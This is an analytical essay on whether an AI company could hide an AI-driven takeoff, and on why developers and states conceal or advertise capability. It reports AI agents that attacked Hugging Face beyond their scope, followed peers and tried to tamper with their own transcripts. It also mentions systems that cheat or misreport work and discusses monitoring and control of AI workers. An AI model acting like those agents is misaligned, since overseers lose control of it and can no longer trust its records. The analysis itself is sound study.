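### When "the model could do it" means something

One objection is that latent capability can be claimed for any model. A language model from 2019 could do a lawyer's work if "with further training" includes changing every connection in its network, and it could pass any exam if the harness contained the answers. If someone says a model has hidden capabilities and blames every failed test on poor elicitation, no test can disprove the claim.

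Whether an ability belongs to the model depends partly on where the help comes from. Astra's adapter gave the model back its own reasoning, so the puzzle-solving was Astra's. If an engineer had put a maze-solving program in the harness, the maze-solving would not have been the model's own. In another of ARC Prize's tests, Astra wrote a maze solver itself, and ARC Prize counts that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. I would credit it mostly to Astra. One check is to put a weaker model in the same harness. If it does just as well, the ability probably lies in the harness. The runs in which McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right are harder to classify. That feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, but not for an open problem in mathematics, where nobody can tell the mathematician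 whether an answer is right.

Claims about latent capability are better stated with a budget. Let s(m, b) be the best success rate that testers can reach on a task with model m when they spend no more than b, counting tokens, staff time, fine-tuning data and existing tools. "The model could do it" then means that s(m, b) is at least some stated rate. The latent part is the difference between s(m, b) and the best rate anyone has observed so far. AISI's result has this form, since any tester with access to the same tasks and models could raise the cap to 50 million tokens and see whether the 14-hour horizon holds up. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the budget describes only one testing configuration.

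The definition has two weak points. If one team spends b and fails, another might have succeeded for the same money, so anyone making the claim has to name the method as well as the sum. The more serious problem is that some abilities stay hidden because nobody has thought of a way to draw them out. Asking a model to think step by step cost almost nothing, but before researchers described the technique in 2022, a team with a generous budget might well have missed it. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later. To address the problem, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which a developer introduces protective measures before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous.

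A large budget also calls for a different kind of test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that a benchmark measures average performance over many tasks, while finding the limit of a model's ability means putting great effort into a few, with people clearing incidental obstacles. One such experiment, in which Anthropic had its model build a C compiler, cost about $20,000. In a test by Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress where earlier models could not, on software rebuilding tasks that would have taken a human engineer weeks. Outside testers can afford few such experiments, while a developer that wants a better training method has much more reason to pay for them.

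## Could a company carry out a takeoff in secret?

A company whose best models are months ahead of its products could also try to hide a takeoff. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum essay, gives the fullest argument that it could succeed, though its author warned that the essay might not meet readers' standards for rigour. Stix and colleagues made a similar case the same year.

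The argument that a company could carry out a takeoff in secret combines four claims. AI systems will do most of the research that improves AI, so few people will need to know how fast that research is going. The company can watch, isolate and wipe its AI systems in ways it could never treat human staff. Older products or investors will pay for the work. The decisive phase will last only months, which is less time than outsiders need to notice and respond.

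### Handing the research to AI systems

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, a single leading developer could use its computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming running costs like today's. Leading companies now employ thousands. The essay describes a very small team of scientists directing thousands of AI workers, with most junior technical staff replaced or moved to other projects. This scenario stops short of full automation, but it requires that few people remain.

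AI systems cannot yet do AI research without people checking their work, and those people can see how much the systems are doing. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of the debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff solve in hours or days, and current systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work. Chan and colleagues also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, so this obstacle to secrecy may not last.

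A company may also need customers to improve its models, because people using a product show where it fails. This is a good objection for some abilities but a weak one for AI research. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on training models on whether their own attempts succeed, and an AI agent can test a change to a training program in the same way, without customers. Biology and other fields may depend on slow, costly feedback from the real world. A secretive company could therefore get much better at AI research while its models stayed mediocre elsewhere. That would be enough to start a takeoff, but not to produce the superiority in every field predicted in the essay.

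### Keeping the circle small

Stix and colleagues write that a company could give access to an internal model to all its staff, to selected teams, or to only a few people, such as the chief executive and the board. They add that AI systems might one day be a model's only users.

AI workers might keep secrets better than people. The essay illustrates this with an imagined researcher on a hidden weapons project in North Korea, who cannot leave for years, takes frequent lie-detector tests, has every conversation monitored and suspects that the news from other teams is fake. Few employers could treat people like this without ruining their work. A company can impose similar controls on AI systems with little difficulty, by recording everything a system receives and produces and erasing its memory after each job.

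The remaining people are harder to control. The essay's author suggests using AI to monitor all internal computer use for attempts to blow the whistle, and to keep likely whistleblowers off sensitive projects. AI assistants could also let employees use restricted information for a task without learning much about the rest of the company's progress. One reviewer doubted that AI companies would treat their staff this way or reorganize so quickly. The author gave this little weight, but the companies' current behavior supports the reviewer's doubt. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that insiders leak milestones and that the industry has a culture of boasting, and more than two dozen insiders have since talked to Axios about unreleased models.

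AI systems can also give a project away. A human researcher might leak a secret, but is unlikely to expose the project by mistakenly attacking another company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, according to Chan and colleagues. A complete record of AI workers' actions protects a secret only if it stays accurate and somebody reads it in time.

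### Paying for it

The essay gives a rough guess of $70 million to $2 trillion for the cost of an intelligence explosion and works with $10 billion to $100 billion, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Private investors have paid for projects of this size. The essay lists the Channel Tunnel, at $21 billion in today's money, the Gorgon gas project in Australia, at $54 billion, and telecommunications networks, at more than $50 billion each. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025.

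These examples are weaker than they look, because everybody knew what the Channel Tunnel was for. Investors asked for tens of billions of dollars would want to know what they were buying, and telling each one would add to the number of people who knew the secret. Governments can pay too, but some of their officials would then have to know. In ten of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, researchers named financial pressure as a reason to release models publicly. A start-up founder among them said that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion or so every year, which they do by showing revenue growth.

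The best reply is that a company can sell a weaker model. One of the interviewed researchers expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Revenue would keep growing while the best model stayed inside the company. According to the essay, a company could also give limited access to industries such as quantitative finance, where expert thinking is very valuable.

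A company can hide a takeoff by selling a weaker product than its internal model only if that product stays competitive. If the product improves as fast as the hidden model, customers can see the acceleration, though after a delay. If the company holds the product back, it may lose customers to rivals.

### Outrunning the outsiders

Stix and colleagues illustrate how automation could compress progress. They take algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and assume that it now improves threefold a year. After t years it has grown from E₀ to

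E(t) = E₀ · 3^t

If AI research systems raised the yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the rate. Tripling it would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, and a normal year's progress would take four months.

Several months of a takeoff might pass unnoticed, because the company could make software progress in its existing data centers without building new ones. The essay's readers replied that progress would probably speed up gradually. The author answered that gradual progress inside the company could still look sudden to outsiders. If a company keeps releasing models at the same intervals while its research accelerates, each release is a bigger improvement than the last.

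Chan and colleagues' calculation, in which progress reaches ten times today's pace about 18 months after full automation, lets us put rough numbers on this exchange. If the returns to research effort stay constant, the pace after t months, relative to today's, follows approximately

pace(t) = 1 / (1 − t/20)

The pace doubles after 10 months, is five times as fast after 16 and ten times as fast after 18. The formula gives an infinite pace at month 20, so something must break down before then. Now suppose that outsiders see everything six months late:

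| Months after full automation | Actual pace | Pace outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 times today's | 1.25 times |
| 16 | 5 times | 2 times |
| 18 | 10 times | 2.5 times |

Gradual acceleration therefore helps outsiders less than the readers supposed, since most of it comes at the end. But 18 months is much longer than the few months envisaged in the essay. The calculation also starts at full automation, which companies would reach after years of partial automation that outsiders have a better chance of following. In May 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic reported early signs that AI was speeding up AI research and promised to publish details of how much its own work had accelerated. Axios called the announcement partly a positioning play, and no law requires the company to keep such a promise once the details become more sensitive.

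Competition would also make secrecy harder, because several companies would probably be racing at once. If a rival six months behind releases its best model, the public learns roughly what the leader could do six months ago. The essay's author replied that several secret intelligence explosions could run in parallel, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* makes the related point that the advantages of automating scarce expertise are too great to give up. But all of the leading companies would have to stay quiet, and a company that is behind has the most to gain from selling what it has. The companies' business models also differ, and *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that Google would be much more likely than OpenAI to use a vastly improved model internally instead of selling it directly to the public.

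### The scenario in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed fictional scenario of how such secrecy might work. It follows an American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind, and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-4. The dates below are from the scenario.

| Date | Inside OpenBrain | Washington | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
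| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress | A few dozen officials know | The public has older models, and Chinese spies know about Agent-2 |
| February | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal | Security officials receive a presentation | China steals Agent-2 |
| May | OpenBrain uses Agent-3, completed in March | The president has seen an early version | Britain's testing institute knows nothing |
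| July | The pace has reached ten times normal | The president lets OpenBrain carry on | The public gets a smaller version of Agent-3 |
| August | Work on Agent-4 continues | The White House grasps what is happening | Close allies get limited access |
| September | Agent-4 raises the pace to 50 times normal | Officials do not yet know that Agent-4 may be untrustworthy | The public has not heard of Agent-4 |
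| October | Staff argue over whether to stop using Agent-4 | Congress issues subpoenas | A whistleblower tells the *New York Times* |

In the notes to the scenario AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 200 company staff and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do. The fictional company, OpenBrain, had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covered only deployment outside the company. OpenBrain also cites the danger of AI that can do AI research to justify telling the public less.

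In the AI 2027 scenario, the public hears of Agent-4 about a month after it appears, a much shorter delay than the wait for public access to a model comparable to Agent-2. But algorithmic progress is then running at 50 times the normal pace, so a one-month delay leaves the public about four years of normal progress behind. The White House sees Agent-2 in February but takes another six months to take the intelligence explosion seriously. China, which officials most want to keep out, learns of Agent-2 before Congress does.

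Competition still partly breaks the secrecy. In July, rivals release models almost as good as the automated programmer OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing a smaller version of Agent-3. The story shows that the premises of the secrecy argument can all hold at once, but it isn't evidence that they will. When they published, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, although their median dates were later. They thought the pace could plausibly be five times slower or faster.

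### Four secrets that held

Past secret projects offer some evidence of how long an organization can hide important work, and from whom.

| Project | Period of secrecy | Who did not know | Who knew or learned early | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | August 1942 to August 1945 | The public, most of Congress, Germany and Japan | The Soviet Union, through spies | The bombing of Hiroshima |
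| Ultra, Britain's intelligence from enemy codes | 1940 to 1974 | Germany during the war, the public until 1974 | The Soviet Union, through a spy | A book that the British government allowed |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | 1970 to 1997 | Academic cryptographers and the public | GCHQ's American counterpart | GCHQ's own disclosure |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | First flight in June 1981 to November 1988 | The public, as to the aircraft itself | Journalists and hobbyists, in outline | A Pentagon announcement |

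The Manhattan Project shows that a large workforce does not rule out secrecy. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating war spending, asked about a mysterious plant in Washington state and dropped the matter at the request of the secretary of war. He learned about the bomb only when he became president in April 1945. In 1944 officials told a handful of congressional leaders, who helped get the funding through Congress without telling their colleagues what it was for.

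Soviet intelligence had several sources at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. One was the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who arrived in 1944. American investigators did not identify him until 1949, so for about five years the people guarding the secret were wrong about who had it.

About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Ultra's center, by early 1945. German officers several times suspected that the British were reading their messages, but each inquiry concluded that the Enigma cipher machine was secure. An observer of a hidden takeoff could explain away evidence in the same way.

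The GCHQ case is the closest parallel to a secret AI algorithm. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Researchers in the United States, unaware of the British work, published the general idea in 1976 and essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ kept its discovery secret for 27 years, but outsiders had the practical method after about four. An AI company that found a better training method might likewise keep its discovery secret long after a rival had found the same method.

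The F-117 stealth fighter was a partial secret. The American government confirmed in 1980 that it was developing stealth aircraft, then flew the F-117 at night from a remote base in Nevada. One crashed in California in 1986, the same year a toy company sold a model of a stealth fighter with an imagined shape that turned out to be wrong. People knew that stealth aircraft were possible, but not what the F-117 looked like or that a squadron was already in service. Similarly, the public may know that a company has a strong internal model without knowing how the company uses it.

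All four secrets lasted much longer than the few months assumed in the takeoff argument. But governments kept them, with wartime censorship or criminal penalties, guarded sites and budgets that did not depend on customers. A private company has little beyond security rules and employment contracts. The Soviet Union also penetrated both wartime projects, so these cases are much better evidence that a takeoff could be hidden from the public and a legislature than that it could be hidden from a rival power. Chan and colleagues note that leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. Nobody could hide that much spending, but a company might still hide its purpose, as the Army did when it built entire towns during the war.

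These four famous secrets are also a biased sample. The sample leaves out projects that leaked in their first month, because people seldom remember them as secret, and this makes secrecy look easier than it is. It also leaves out projects that are still secret, which makes secrecy look harder and shorter-lived than it is. Nobody knows which omission has the larger effect, so these cases can show that long secrecy is possible but not how often attempts succeed.

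### How likely its proponents think it is

The essay calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". A footnote sounds more confident, saying that if an explosion happens in the next few years, it may well be secret. Neither statement includes a number or predicts that an explosion will happen.

Field and colleagues asked researchers a narrower question, whether companies would publicly deploy models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six gave a more qualified answer. A company can keep a model internal and still tell the government or the public that it exists, so the ten were not necessarily predicting secrecy.

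If automating research leads to a takeoff, a company's ability to hide it depends most on how long the decisive phase lasts, because almost every obstacle to secrecy takes time to work. Investors ask questions at the next funding round, rivals catch up after some months, and employees need time to decide to speak and find somebody who believes them. A phase of three or four months could end before any of this mattered. Over two years, outsiders would have several chances to find out, and the company would need state protection similar to the Manhattan Project's to keep the secret. The evidence on duration is among the weakest in the argument, because it is unclear how far limits on computing power would slow an automated company, and Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on whether long training runs would.

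## Why developers and states conceal or advertise capability

A company that could hide a takeoff might still prefer to talk about it. Much of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from the companies that built them, which published it because they expected to gain something. But the same announcement that impresses investors may also alarm legislators and help rivals, so the company has to weigh these reactions together.

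### What a developer gains by talking

The most obvious reasons to advertise capability are to win customers and raise capital. According to Axios, OpenAI billed GPT-6 Astra at its launch in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it a "generational leap in capability" and said it could qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like power. A company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars has good reason to make such claims.

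Companies also advertise abilities that they expect but do not yet have. Stix and colleagues collected several such forecasts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. In March of that year, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Companies risk little by making such forecasts, because nobody can test them when they are made. Amodei's is hard to check even afterwards, because it is unclear whose code he meant.

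A famous product also makes it easier to attract good researchers, who can earn a high salary at many companies.

A company may also tell a government about a capability to get something in return. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers disclose what their internal systems can do in exchange for access to energy and better security. Axios mentions a letter in which the big AI companies warned about cyberattacks and called for "collective action". A company that is first to describe a danger also gets an early say in the rules for dealing with it.

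### What it risks

Rivals learn from an announcement even if it contains no technical detail, because once they know that something works, they know which expensive experiments are worth running. A large public lead might discourage some competitors, but those who believe that the first company to automate research will win everything are more likely to increase their spending. Stix and colleagues describe this "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead is best placed to extend its lead, and expect companies to release less of their best work as a result.

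Fear of theft is another reason to conceal capability, because foreign intelligence services can learn from an announcement which company to attack and roughly what they would get. Acharya and Delaney point out in AI Frontiers that internal models are the first to develop dangerous abilities such as hacking and bioweapon design. These models also help to build their successors, so a single security failure could affect later generations.

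A government that learns of a frightening capability might regulate or nationalize the company, or halt its work, and public alarm makes each of these more likely. Fear of nationalization is the hardest motive for concealment to document, because a company that hid a model for that reason would be unlikely to say so.

Most documented cases of concealment are partial, since complete concealment leaves no public record. In July 2025 OpenAI published its Olympiad result but held the model back, and in 2026 Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview. Both companies gained publicity while keeping control of their models. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, became public through a newspaper.

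### Why silence tends to break down, and when it doesn't

Economists have a theory of when sellers reveal what they know about their products. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces its best-known result to separate papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Suppose that sellers know the quality of their products and buyers don't. A seller can prove its quality at no cost or stay silent, but cannot lie. Grossman and Milgrom showed that nearly every seller will then reveal its quality, even if no law requires it.

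Suppose three firms have qualities of 90, 60 and 30. Buyers know the three qualities but not which firm has which, so they value a silent firm at the average quality of all the silent firms.

| Firms still silent | Value of a silent firm | Who gains by revealing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 60 and 30 | 60 | The 90 firm, which gets 90 instead of 60 |
| 60 and 30 | 45 | The 60 firm, which gets 60 instead of 45 |
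| 30 | 30 | Nobody |

The best firm reveals its quality first. This lowers the value of silence, so the next firm reveals its quality too. Economists call this "unraveling". By the end, buyers know the quality of all three firms, even though the firm with a quality of 30 never said anything.

Now suppose that revealing costs something. A firm of quality q reveals only if

q − c > S

where c is the cost of revealing and S is the value that buyers put on a silent firm. If c is 25, the 90 firm still reveals, because it keeps 65 and would get 60 by staying silent. S then falls to 45. The 60 firm would keep only 35 by revealing, so it stays silent, and so does the 30 firm. Buyers can no longer tell these two apart. They undervalue the better one by 15 and overvalue the worse one by 15. The 60 firm would speak up only if the cost were below 15. If the cost were above 30 and every firm were still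 silent, even the 90 firm would lose by going first.

Publishing a test score takes an AI developer little effort, but other people may use the news against it. Rivals can copy the approach, thieves can pick their target, and officials may write rules or step in. The harm probably grows with capability. Suppose outsiders would value three firms at 90, 60 and 30 if they knew each firm's capability, and at the average of 60 if all three stayed silent. Suppose also that revealing its capability would set the top firm back 50, because it has the most to lose, and the other two only 5 each. If all three start out silent, speaking would leave them with 40, 55 and 25, respectively. Each does better with the 60 it gets by staying silent, so nobody speaks. When the strongest firm has a good reason to stay silent, outsiders can't take silence as a sign of weakness, so weaker firms can use it to hide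 how capable they are.

Unraveling also assumes that sellers know their own quality, but AI developers often don't know what their models can do until somebody finds the right way to draw it out. A silent firm may therefore have nothing to hide. Suppose that a firm's quality is equally likely to be 90, 60 or 30, and that it has an even chance of never having tested itself. Firms that knew they were a 90 or a 60 would disclose it, so three out of four silent firms would be untested, and buyers would value a silent firm at 52.5. A firm that knew it was a 30 would gain 22.5 by keeping quiet. Forcing firms to publish everything they find can make this worse by discouraging testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings. An AI developer that had to publish every dangerous ability it discovered would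 have a similar reason not to look.

Buyers also have to treat silence as a bad sign, and many people don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to share it with another. The informed players tended to share good news and withhold bad news, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. People watching AI companies get very little such feedback, because they seldom learn what a quiet company withheld.

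An AI developer can also hide its best work without seeming silent. If its public model rates 60 and its internal model rates 90, it can keep publishing results about the public one, and outsiders may not notice that anything is missing. This is probably the most serious limit on applying the theory to a hidden takeoff, because buyers cannot penalize a silence they don't notice.

The same capability score can be good news to a customer and bad news to a regulator, while evidence that a model is hard to control is bad news to almost everyone. The laboratory result suggests that companies will publish high scores more quickly than safety failures. Axios reported in September 2026 that, with very light federal regulation, companies decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour.

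Sometimes a whole industry withholds bad news about its products. According to Dranove and Jin, all cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking because the news would have reduced demand for every brand, even though some cigarettes may be less harmful than others. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, often volunteer that their products might be catastrophically dangerous, and many people suspect that these warnings are marketing.

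### Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also claiming that the product is powerful. The warning can attract investors who want a share of something world-changing, and it can encourage rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. It also makes the company look responsible.

The timing of some warnings supports the suspicion. Two days before Astra's launch, Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI's growing abilities. According to Axios, the warning was part of a preview of Astra, so readers got it along with the sales pitch.

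Forecasts provide weaker support. Stix and colleagues list dates that company heads had given for AGI: 2026 to 2027 at Anthropic, before 2029 at OpenAI, 2029 at the chipmaker NVIDIA and 2030 at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two eminent AI researchers, gave ranges in 2023 that together ran from 2028 to 2043. The company dates are generally earlier, which may be because the companies have products to sell or because they made their forecasts later, after AI had advanced quickly. People outside the companies also expected AGI within a couple of decades, so the companies did not invent the idea to raise money.

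The best evidence against the suspicion is behaviour that costs money. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone, and OpenAI could have gone ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Both companies gave up revenue when they needed it. How much they gave up is hard to judge from outside, because a company short of chips may not be able to serve many more customers, and limiting a product to a few partners may make it seem more desirable to everyone else.

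A warning is weak evidence of danger if the company would have issued it anyway. Suppose a company would warn the public 90% of the time if its model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not. For someone who starts with even odds, the warning raises the probability of danger only to 60%. If the company would withhold a dangerous model 50% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, withholding raises the probability from even odds to 83%. These percentages are invented, but they show why withholding a model should count as stronger evidence of danger than warning about it.

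Some of the dangers have also been real. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found a record of one OpenAI agent reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, so OpenAI did not choose when the story broke, and a break-in at another company is bad publicity.

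A chief executive can sincerely fear a product and know that the fear helps to sell it, so the motive for a warning is weak evidence of whether it is true. For a hidden takeoff, the larger problem is that years of grand claims make a true one easier to ignore. If an employee announced that an intelligence explosion had begun, many readers would take it for more hype, and the company would benefit from their disbelief even if it had not planned it.

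### Why a secret weapon cannot deter

States face a similar choice about whether to conceal or advertise their weapons. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) begins with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The machine works, but it cannot deter an attack because the Soviets have kept it secret.

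To deter an opponent is to persuade it that attacking would cost more than it would gain. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites a formula from Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state:

deterrence = capability × will × belief

"Belief" here is the opponent's belief in the other two terms. Because the terms multiply, a weapon the opponent has never heard of has no deterrent effect, however powerful it is.

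Some weapons stop working once the opponent knows about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a technique that disables missiles through a flaw in their electronics may fail once the enemy fixes the flaw. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. A state could instead claim a capability without proving it, but the opponent may not believe the claim.

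In their article *Conceal or Reveal* (winter 2019/20), Green and Long ask when a state should reveal a secret military capability during a long peacetime rivalry. Most earlier work stressed that states have little incentive to do so, but Green and Long think a long rivalry changes those incentives. Holmes explains that such a rivalry is largely a contest for the opinion of allies, possible allies, voters and enemies, who tend to side with the likely winner. A state might accept some loss of military advantage to look strong.

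Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the rival would struggle to respond. Their 2017 essay gives a case at each extreme. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a program called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. It made sense to hide the program because it gave a unique advantage that the Soviets could have countered fairly easily. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, which let it show that the Soviets had lied about the shooting. That ability was less special, and the Soviets would have found it hard to change their procedures.

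A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. This suggests the deception worked, but part of the story comes from a man who helped design it, and the Soviets might have failed to find a countermeasure even without the deception.

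Secrecy also makes a capability harder to use. Holmes notes that a weapon may perform badly if its crews never practise with it under realistic conditions. According to Green and Long, even some participants in classified war games aren't told how secret weapons work and have to trust them; one organizer called this "magic pixie dust". A government that restricts knowledge of an AI system to a few officials would have the same trouble fitting the system into its plans.

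The theory implies that a state should treat different AI abilities differently. It would usually hide a system that breaks into networks through particular security holes, because defenders who learn of the holes can close them, as with CANOPY WING. A general ability to do research is more like the tank, since a rival cannot counter it just by knowing about it, but the rival might copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed this risk in *Correspondence*, an exchange over Green and Long's article. Copying matters more for AI than for aircraft, because a training method is only information and a rival with enough chips can start using it quickly. A state with a lead in AI would therefore do best to display results and hide methods, much as OpenAI did with its Olympiad solutions.

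### Bluffing, and pretending to be weak

States also lie about how strong they are. In *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, Mihalka (1982) finds a consistent pattern in Soviet claims about long-range nuclear forces: "when weak, feigning strength; when strong, feigning parity".

In July 1955 Western visitors to a Soviet air show watched 29 heavy bombers fly past, though later estimates put the number in service at about ten. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force even more. In August 1957 it announced a successful test of a missile that could reach any part of the world, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon claimed that factories were producing such missiles in quantity. In November 1959 he boasted that the Soviet stockpile could wipe out all probable opponents. The first Soviet intercontinental missile went on combat duty two months later, and the Soviets had deployed only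 two by the end of 1960. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the source for those figures, reports that Khrushchev explained the exaggeration to his son by saying the number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as the Americans believed in Soviet power.

The bluff worked for a while. Many Americans believed in a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. But after he took office, his administration learned from reconnaissance flights how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Mihalka concludes that the boasting embarrassed the Soviet Union and led to a larger American arms program, which left the Soviets further behind.

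Very few documents show the Soviets planning this deception. Mihalka mostly infers it from the mismatch between Soviet claims and actual capability, which is not in serious doubt. He also draws heavily on Horelick and Rush's *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965), an earlier study for the RAND research institute, so the two works are not independent evidence. The son's account is more direct, but it is a family memory.

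States sometimes pretend to be weak because an earlier bluff worked too well. In the late 1930s, exaggerated reports of German strength in the British press were pushing Britain to rearm, so the Germans spread the story that their own program would only match Britain's. In 1956, the Soviets showed a visiting American general just seven heavy bombers and some outdated factories. Mihalka thinks they wanted to undo the impression left by the previous year's air show.

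An AI developer could feign weakness by selling only its weaker models, which would look like ordinary business. A struggling company could instead exaggerate its capability, for the same reason Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength. It cannot exaggerate the models it sells for long, because customers will test them, but it has much more room to exaggerate its unreleased models. American aircraft could photograph Soviet missile sites, while outsiders have no comparable way to inspect an unreleased model.

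### Fear of attack

A state may also hide its strength to avoid a preventive attack, in which an enemy strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies this idea to AI, arguing that a state close to controlling AI far beyond human ability would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage the project. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as strikes on data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argues it could deter any state from racing for dominance.

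Rivals' threat to attack an AI project works only if they can see the project in time, but the threat also gives the state running the project a strong reason to hide it. This incentive is greatest in the middle of a takeoff, when the AI is advanced enough to alarm other countries and provoke an attack but not yet good enough to deter one. A state might therefore stay silent throughout the takeoff and announce the result at the end.

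Rivals can work this out, so they might attack on suspicion alone. A state that isn't racing therefore has a reason to be open, if it can prove it has nothing hidden. This is much harder to prove for software than for missile silos.

### How the balance shifts when AI does the research

Leading AI developers now have strong reasons to advertise their capabilities. They need money, customers and staff, and their competitors are close enough that a silent company would seem to have fallen behind. They have more reason to conceal a specific method that rivals could copy, or an ability that would frighten a government into acting. A state has the strongest reason to reveal a capability when it wants to prevent an attack soon, has a substitute for what it reveals, and faces a rival that is slow to respond. It conceals a capability when the enemy could cheaply fix the weakness it exploits, or when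 the weapon isn't finished.

Automated research weakens most of a developer's reasons to advertise its capability. A company whose AI systems do the research needs fewer recruits. Its chips may also become more valuable for running automated researchers than for serving customers, in which case advertising would attract customers it would rather not serve. Dranove and Jin note that high-quality sellers with limited capacity, such as teaching hospitals, gain little from disclosure. Automated research also strengthens the reasons for secrecy, because a thief who stole the best model would gain a research workforce and a government would have much more reason to intervene.

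The worked case suggests that the change to silence could be abrupt. Suppose the cost of revealing rises slowly from 25 while the 90 firm is already disclosing. Buyers expect it to disclose, so they value any silent firm at 45, and the 90 firm keeps disclosing until the cost reaches 45. If it then goes silent and buyers come to expect silence, they value a silent firm at 60 again, and the cost would have to fall below 30 before the 90 firm had a reason to resume. A habit of announcing results can therefore survive a fair amount of pressure, but it is hard to restore once an industry loses it. Real audiences don't calculate averages like this, though investors do notice when a company stops publishing scores it had always published.

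A developer's most lasting reason to reveal its capabilities is probably its need for things that software cannot supply, such as chips, electricity, money and official permission. But it can request these privately from a few investors and officials.

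## Why public impressions of AI trail the frontier

Much of what AI can do is publicly known and available, but that alone does not keep public impressions up to date. For most of 2026, anyone willing to pay could use a model close to the best one announced, yet many people still judged AI by far weaker ones.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, wrote in an April 2026 post on X that he saw "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability" (quoted in Axios' *The three realities of AI*). On his account, many people tried the free version of ChatGPT in 2025, saw it make silly mistakes and let that shape their opinion. He wrote that this group and the people who pay for the best models talk past each other, because the second group uses those models professionally for programming, mathematics or research and watches them finish work that would take a person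 days.

Axios reports that Karpathy spends 16 hours a day giving commands to swarms of AI agents, and according to Fortune (2026), he joined a leading AI company's pretraining team about a month after the post. His post was an informed opinion about what he saw in his own feed, so each part of it needs separate evidence.

### Old models and easy questions

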